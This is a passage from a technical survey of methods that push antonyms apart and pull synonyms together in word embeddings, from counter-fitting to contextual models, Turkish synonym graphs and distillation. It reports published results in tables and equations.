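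Counter-fitting removes the listed antonyms from a word's neighbourhood but can leave words that are not synonyms. In a restaurant system, a loose neighbour like "afford" may help, because a user who says it is probably talking about price. A robustness test, however, needs words that can replace each other in a sentence, and neither the constraints nor SimLex-999 tests for that.

### Applications that gained little

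The same swaps can also produce extra training data. A program copies a labelled review, replaces some words with synonyms and adds the copy to the training set under the same label. *A Survey on Data Augmentation for Text Classification* (2021) describes this practice and its obvious danger, which is that a swap can turn "the movie was fantastic" into "the movie was horrible" while the label stays positive. Li and colleagues tried to prevent this by using counter-fitted vectors and letting a language model choose the replacement that best fitted the sentence, with mixed results. Other work that filtered replacements with a language model did not improve accuracy on the ordinary test set but did make the classifier more resistant to attacks.

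The survey attributes the mixed results to the smaller choice of replacements, on the grounds that the vectors have to be trained on the task at hand. This is doubtful, because counter-fitting adjusts vectors that are already trained and needs no text from the task. However, its published vocabulary covers only frequent words, and a text on a specialized subject will contain many others. Another likely reason for the mixed results is that a classifier trained on enough labelled reviews has already learned which words are favourable, so adding a copy of a review with "good" in place of "great" improves it little.

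The amount of training probably explains much of the difference between applications. Light-LS is not trained on examples of its task, so every error in the vectors can reach the text, and it gained up to 16.5 points. The Neural Belief Tracker is trained on 600 dialogues and gained between 1.5 and 6.6 points in most comparisons. The sentiment classifier in the original retrofitting experiments was trained on 6,920 sentences and gained at most 1.6 points on the four published sets of vectors. The comparison is rough because these scores measure different things, but the gains shrink as training data grows, as the tracker example would lead us to expect. A trained layer can learn to give more weight to the directions that separate "cheap" from "expensive", and the more examples it has, the less it helps to adjust the vectors with a lexicon beforehand.

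In dialogue state tracking, adjusted vectors probably help most with words missing from the training examples. A tracker that has often seen "expensive" but never "overpriced" has only the vector of "overpriced" to go by. A sentiment classifier also encounters unseen words, but a review usually contains several other words that express the same sentiment, while the price in a restaurant request may depend on a single word.

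## Synonyms and antonyms in contextual and current embedding models

Retrofitting, counter-fitting and Attract-Repel all modify a table of fixed vectors, one for each word. Since about 2018, most language software has instead computed a word's vector from the sentence around it. BERT, the best-known early model of this kind, still starts from a table of input vectors, one for each word or piece of a word. Its layers then mix each vector with those of the surrounding words, so "light" gets different output vectors in "a light suitcase" and "a light bulb". These output vectors are called contextual vectors and are not stored in a table.

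One could counter-fit the input embedding table, but the layers above it were trained on the original vectors, so pushing "cheap" and "expensive" apart in the input may not separate them in the output. One can instead use a lexicon to adjust the network's weights, a transformation added to the network, or the output vectors. The review *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024) describes a procedure for the output vectors that derives static vectors from contextual ones and then retrofits them. The result is again a fixed table with one vector for all the senses of a word.

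### Paraphrases as constraints

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Retrofitting Contextualized Word Embeddings with Paraphrases*, added a transformation to ELMo, a contextual model that reads each sentence in both directions. ELMo can give the same word very different vectors in two sentences that mean the same thing, and they wanted to fix this rather than the closeness of opposites. For example, the vectors for "bigger" in "How can I make bigger my arms?" and "How do I make my arms bigger?" are 6.42 apart, which is further than "small" in a sentence about a window is from "large" in a sentence about a suitcase. In one paraphrase corpus, 41.5% of the words shared by two paraphrases had vectors further apart than those of "large" and "small" are on average.

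The constraints are therefore pairs of sentences, not pairs of words. The method multiplies every input vector by a learned table $M$ and leaves ELMo's 93.6 million weights alone. Write $d_{S_1,S_2}(Mw)$ for the distance between the output vectors of word $w$ in sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$. For each word that two paraphrases share, the cost is

$$\tau\big(d_{S_1,S_2}(Mw)+\gamma-d_{\hat S_1,\hat S_2}(Mw)\big)$$

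where $\hat S_1$ and $\hat S_2$ are two sentences that contain the word but are not paraphrases, and $\tau$ again turns negative numbers into zero. With a margin $\gamma$ of 3, a word that is 4 apart in paraphrases and 5 apart in unrelated sentences costs 2. It costs nothing once the second distance exceeds the first by 3. This is Paragram's comparison with a rival, applied to occurrences of one word.

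A second term keeps $M$ close to a rotation, which prevents all the vectors from collapsing into one. Rotating finished static vectors would not change the similarities between them, but rotating ELMo's inputs can help because its layers produce different outputs for the rotated vectors.

The table shows the average distance between two occurrences of a shared word, on the test sets of three paraphrase corpora.

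| | MRPC | Quora | PAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases, original ELMo | 3.35 | 3.17 | 4.03 |
| Paraphrases, retrofitted | 1.80 | 1.34 | 1.21 |
| Other sentence pairs, original ELMo | 3.97 | 4.42 | 6.26 |
| Other sentence pairs, retrofitted | 4.73 | 5.49 | 6.54 |

Shi and colleagues' method raised accuracy on film-review sentiment from 86.3% with the original ELMo to 89.3%. On a question-answering test with a misleading sentence added to each passage, the share of exactly correct answers rose from 36.1% to 40.8%. The sentiment gain is less certain because they took the original ELMo's scores from another paper, so small differences in the classifier could account for part of it. The method has no step that pushes antonyms apart.

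### Word pairs as training data for BERT

*Specializing Unsupervised Pretraining Models for Word-Level Semantic Similarity* (Lauscher, Vulić and colleagues, 2019) uses the lexicon while training the network. BERT normally learns from two tasks, filling in hidden words and judging whether two sentences follow each other. The paper's version, LIBERT, adds a third task, judging whether two words are similar in meaning. The correct pairs are the synonyms and the pairs of a word and its immediate generalisation that Vulić and Korhonen had used with Attract-Repel. The program makes two false pairs from each correct one by replacing each word in turn with the word in the batch that is closest to the remaining word in fastText. Training alternates between a batch of text and a batch of word pairs.

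The training uses no list of antonyms. Because fastText places opposites close together, a word's opposite can still appear in a false pair, but only if both words are in the same small batch.

The researchers trained BERT and LIBERT from scratch in the same way and compared them on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks. After two million training steps, LIBERT beat BERT on nine of ten test sets and tied on the tenth. Most gains were small, such as from 89.7 to 90.8 on classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The larger gains came on a hand-made set of sentence pairs that tests particular phenomena. On pairs whose relationship depends on a negative prefix or suffix, BERT scored 51.3 and LIBERT 72.0, where 100 is perfect.

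LIBERT also improved lexical simplification. On the 500 sentences used earlier to test Light-LS, the share of words that the program replaced with an accepted simpler one rose from 59.2% with BERT to 65.4% with LIBERT. BERT was a weak starting point, since Light-LS had reached 66.0% with unadjusted GloVe vectors. Lauscher and colleagues trained their models on Wikipedia alone, in batches of 16 against 256 for the original BERT. They found that the gains persisted with further training, but the gain on the hand-made set as a whole fell from 6.0 points after one million steps to 2.5 after two million. It is therefore uncertain whether a fully trained model would benefit as much.

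Training a language model from scratch is expensive, and Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2021), in *LEXFIT*, showed that a short course of further training can be enough. Their method passes the two words of a pair through the same pretrained BERT, each on its own without a sentence, and averages the outputs into one vector per word. It then adjusts BERT's weights in two passes through the word pairs. They tried several losses, one of which classifies pairs as synonyms, antonyms or unrelated. Another, which uses only synonyms, compares each pair $(w_i,v_i)$ with the other words $v_j$ in the batch:

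$$L=-\sum_i S(w_i,v_i)+\sum_i\log\sum_{j\neq i}e^{S(w_i,v_j)},\qquad S=20\cos$$

A negative example whose cosine similarity is 0.1 higher gets about seven times the weight, so training pushes away several close negatives, while Attract-Repel pushes away only the closest one.

After the training, the program feeds BERT each of the 100,000 most frequent words in isolation and stores the resulting vectors. The output is again a static table, so a word has the same vector in every sentence. The training also changes the vectors of words outside the lexicon, because all words share the adjusted weights, whereas post-specialisation needed a separate network to do this.

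On a similarity benchmark of 1,888 English pairs, unadjusted BERT vectors scored 0.518 and fastText vectors 0.442. In Spanish, Polish and Russian, unadjusted BERT did slightly worse than fastText. The adjusted BERT vectors beat both unadjusted BERT and fastText across eight languages and four types of test, although the constraints for the seven languages other than English were noisy machine translations. Vulić and colleagues think BERT already contains the lexical knowledge and the training only exposes it. The lists might instead supply the knowledge, as they did when Attract-Repel started from random vectors. Vulić and colleagues removed listed pairs from the similarity test, so simple memorising can't explain the results, but the test words can still occur in other constraints. Their finding that the method works even with few constraints is better support for their view.

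### Opposites in newer vectors

A March 2026 study, *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections* (Luisto, 2026), suggests that general-purpose embedding models still do not separate opposites by cosine. Luisto looked up the words from a standard collection of English synonym and antonym pairs in five sets of vectors: word2vec, GloVe, BERT's input vectors, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and text-embedding-3-large. As a control, Luisto also paired the same words at random.

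Synonym pairs and antonym pairs had similar cosine distributions, as did the two sets of random pairs. The comparison uses plots, without averages or a measure of overlap, so it doesn't show how much the newer models have improved. But the similar distributions mean that no cosine threshold would reliably separate synonyms from antonyms.

Luisto also trained classifiers to tell synonym pairs from antonym pairs. The table shows the share of correct answers when no word occurred in both the training and the test pairs.

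| Vectors | Numbers per vector | Words covered | Linear classifier | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 300 | 9,056 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| GloVe | 300 | 9,250 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| BERT, input vectors | 768 | 4,783 | 0.47 | 0.70 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 9,405 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 3,072 | 9,405 | 0.52 | 0.85 |

The linear classifier does no better than guessing, but this is weak evidence about the vectors. If its input is the difference between two vectors, swapping the words reverses the input's sign, so it has to give "cheap, expensive" and "expensive, cheap" opposite scores, although both are antonym pairs. The neural network doesn't have this limit, and its results show that newer vectors contain more of the distinction between synonyms and antonyms than word2vec vectors do. Luisto got up to 0.97 by first projecting all the pairs onto a plane,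 where they form a swirl. That projection also uses the vectors of the test pairs, so the result is not comparable with that of a classifier that labels new pairs one at a time.

The vectors inside language models show the same contrast between their cosine similarity and the information they encode. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, examined Pythia-70M (70 million parameters), GPT-2 (124 million) and Llama 3.1 8B (eight billion). They drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs from WordNet.

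Diera and Scherp first compared cosines at the input, middle and final layers. In Pythia, the cosines separated synonyms from antonyms modestly at the input and not at all in the later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the vectors became nearly identical whatever the relation between the words, though a slight difference reappeared in Llama's final layer. The paper calls cosine similarity "a poor diagnostic of relational encoding". When even unrelated words have nearly identical vectors, a direction that all the vectors share probably dominates the cosine, as in the earlier example.

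Then they put each pair into short sentences such as "The word A relates to B" and trained a linear classifier, or probe, to name the relation from the model's internal vectors. These are the accuracies at the best layer, where guessing among the five classes would give 0.20:

| Relation | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| General word to specific word | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
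| Specific word to general word | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Synonyms | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Unrelated words | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Antonyms are the easiest relation for the probe to identify in all three models, although cosine similarity does not reveal them. Spelling may partly explain this, since many WordNet antonyms differ only by a prefix, as "happy" and "unhappy" do. The probe is also sensitive to the sentence template. Its accuracy in Llama, averaged over relations and layers, fell from 0.72 to 0.47 with a template it had not seen, although accuracy at the best layer stayed about the same.

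The researchers checked whether the signal was more than a coincidence by breaking Llama's internal vectors into 32,768 components and selecting the 256 that mattered most to the probe for each relation. Adding the antonym components to unrelated pairs raised the share that the probe classified as antonyms by 79 percentage points. Removing them from true antonym pairs changed the probe's answer in 62% of cases. The researchers did not test whether these interventions change the text that Llama writes.

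The two studies are consistent because they give the models different tasks. In Luisto's, the model computes each word's vector separately, while in Diera and Scherp's it processes both words in one sentence and can compare them. A search engine works in the first way because it has to compute the vectors of its documents before it receives a query. It therefore cannot use what Llama computes when it processes "cheap" and "expensive" together.

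*The Importance of Context in the Evaluation of Word Embeddings* (Fodor, De Deyne and Suzuki, 2023) compared a range of models with several sets of human ratings. The embeddings did reasonably well overall but failed to account for how people judge antonyms and words with several senses.

### Sentences with one word reversed

Most current embedding models produce vectors for whole sentences, and search engines compare these vectors by cosine. Li, Michail and colleagues (2025), in *Sentence Smith*, tested 29 of these models on sentences whose meaning a program had changed. The program turns a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, replaces a random word in the graph with a WordNet antonym, and generates a new sentence from the altered graph. It keeps only the pairs that a separate model, reading the old and new sentences together, classifies as contradictory with more than 90% confidence.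 Two people who checked 200 of the results agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of them.

Each test has an original sentence, a paraphrase of it, and an altered version of it. The embedding model fails if the altered sentence is at least as similar to the original as the paraphrase is. The models failed in 31.0% of cases with antonyms, 29.2% with an added negation, 20.8% with two roles swapped ("the snake bites the tiger" becomes "the tiger bites the snake"), 10.3% with something left out, and 8.7% with a word replaced by a more general one.

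The test is strict because an altered sentence shares nearly all its words with the original, while many of the paraphrases share fewer than half. A model fails when reversing the meaning of one word moves the vector less than rewording the whole sentence does. Such a failure would still lead a search engine to wrongly rank the altered sentence above the paraphrase.

Adjusting word vectors would only partly help. Suppose a sentence vector is the sum of ten perpendicular unit word vectors. If an antonym with cosine $c$ to the original word replaces one of them, the cosine between the two sentences is $(9+c)/10$. A paraphrase that keeps four words and replaces six with synonyms of cosine $s$ gets $(4+6s)/10$.

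| Word vectors | Antonym cosine | Synonym cosine | Altered sentence | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Antonyms pushed apart | 0 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Synonyms pulled together | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Both | 0 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Only the combination gives the right order in this example, and the contradictory sentence still has a cosine of 0.90. Models that read the whole sentence are not limited to averaging static word vectors. In the test, komninos, a baseline that does average them, has the lowest overall score, 0.50, and sentence-t5-large has the highest, 0.87.

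General benchmarks only moderately predict this ability. The ranking of the 29 models correlated at 0.54 with their ranking on MTEB, a large collection of embedding tasks, and the top model on MTEB came 20th.

### A classifier for Turkish synonyms

If a classifier can identify the relation between two words by reading them together, cosine similarity is needed only to find candidate pairs. Tosun, Ezerceli and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Beyond Cosine Similarity* to build a graph of Turkish synonyms with 15 million terms, largely from law and other specialised fields.

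One paper on Turkish rejects counter-fitting as unsuitable because it depends on large, reliable lexicons. Turkish builds words by adding endings, so one root can have hundreds of forms, and the existing Turkish lexicons, which come from translation or limited expert work, list few of them. This objection holds for counter-fitting, which would leave most of the 15 million terms without a constraint. It is weaker against two methods the paper does not test, post-specialisation, which also moves the vectors of words missing from the lexicon, and morph-fitting, which uses rules to derive constraints from word endings.

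The classifier learns from 148,367 labelled synonym pairs, 87,967 antonym pairs and 606,612 co-hyponym pairs, according to the companion paper, *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages*. Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 98% of them for about $65, and a dictionary supplied the rest. Counter-fitting worked in English in 2016 with far fewer pairs, so the language model had in effect already solved the shortage of constraints. The classifier adds the ability to handle pairs that are not on the list.

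The pipeline has four main steps:

1. An embedding model, fine-tuned on Turkish synonyms, gives each term a vector.
2. A search finds up to 100 neighbours of each term with a cosine above 0.70, which yields about 1.3 billion candidate pairs.
3. The classifier reads the two terms of each pair together and labels them synonyms, antonyms or co-hyponyms. The program keeps synonyms with a confidence above 0.70 and drops a pair if the classifier calls it antonyms when the order is reversed. About 520 million pairs remain.
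4. A clustering program groups the terms into 2.9 million sets, with a median size of three.

The last step has to prevent chains like the one from "average" to "nasty" in retrofitting. In Turkish, "sıcak" (hot) leads to "acı", which means both spicy and painful, and from there to sadness and depression. A term therefore joins a group only if it is linked to more than half of the members. Each term belongs to one group, so "yüz", which means both "face" and "hundred", is grouped only with words for the face.

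On its validation data the classifier found 93% of the antonym pairs, and 91% of the pairs it labelled antonyms were correct. Of the pairs it labelled synonyms, 24% were not synonyms. Since nearly all the labels came from Gemini, these figures mostly measure agreement with Gemini. The 520 million surviving pairs amount to at least 35 synonyms per term, far more than most words have, even allowing for the abbreviations and misspellings in the list. The clustering discards many of these links, but the paper reports no human check of the final groups.

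The companion paper also trained an embedding model directly on the labelled pairs, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms away, much as counter-fitting does. The correct synonym came first in 90% of searches. Pushing co-hyponyms away as well made the results worse.

### Synonyms and antonyms in distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. In *Decoder-based Sense Knowledge Distillation*, Wang, Zaki and colleagues (2026) added synonym and antonym lists to this process for models that generate text. Their teachers were Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with 32 layers, and their students kept 16.

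They ran the teacher over Wikipedia and other text and collected up to 2,000 contextual vectors for each token, a word or piece of a word. They then clustered each token's vectors into five or ten groups and used the group averages to represent its senses. They took synonyms and antonyms from Wiktionary and Roget's thesaurus, and derived more with a rule that removes negative prefixes and suffixes. Since "unkind" and "friendly" are antonyms, the rule makes "kind" and "friendly" synonyms. It also makes "accurate" and "fault" antonyms, because "accurate" and "faultless" are synonyms.

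At each sampled position in the training text, the program looks up the senses of the next token, its synonyms and its antonyms. It keeps the five senses on each side that are closest to the teacher's own vector, which helps to select the intended meaning. The student's vector $n$ then has the additional loss

$$\beta_p\,\operatorname{mean}_{p}\,D(n,p)+\beta_n\,\operatorname{mean}_{a}\,\tau\big(\gamma-D(n,a)\big)$$

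where $D$ is the squared distance divided by the number of dimensions, $p$ runs over the senses of the token and its synonyms, and $a$ over those of its antonyms. As in counter-fitting, synonyms always pull, while antonyms push only until they reach a set distance. The student doesn't need the lists once training ends.

| Student | Science questions (ARC) | General knowledge (MMLU) | Reading comprehension (SQuAD) |
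|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ordinary distillation | 77.9 | 61.3 | 68.6 |
| Llama, with senses and word lists | 79.7 | 64.4 | 69.1 |
| Mistral, ordinary distillation | 61.1 | 52.0 | 57.8 |
| Mistral, with senses and word lists | 64.8 | 54.4 | 58.1 |

The additional loss raised scores on these three benchmarks and on two tests of common sense, and it lengthened training by about 5%. The word lists' contribution to these gains is unknown. Only about 14% of tokens have listed synonyms and antonyms, while the sense vectors apply far more widely, and Wang and colleagues did not test the sense vectors alone. They also weighted the pull and the push equally in every run, so the experiments don't show whether pushing antonyms away helped.
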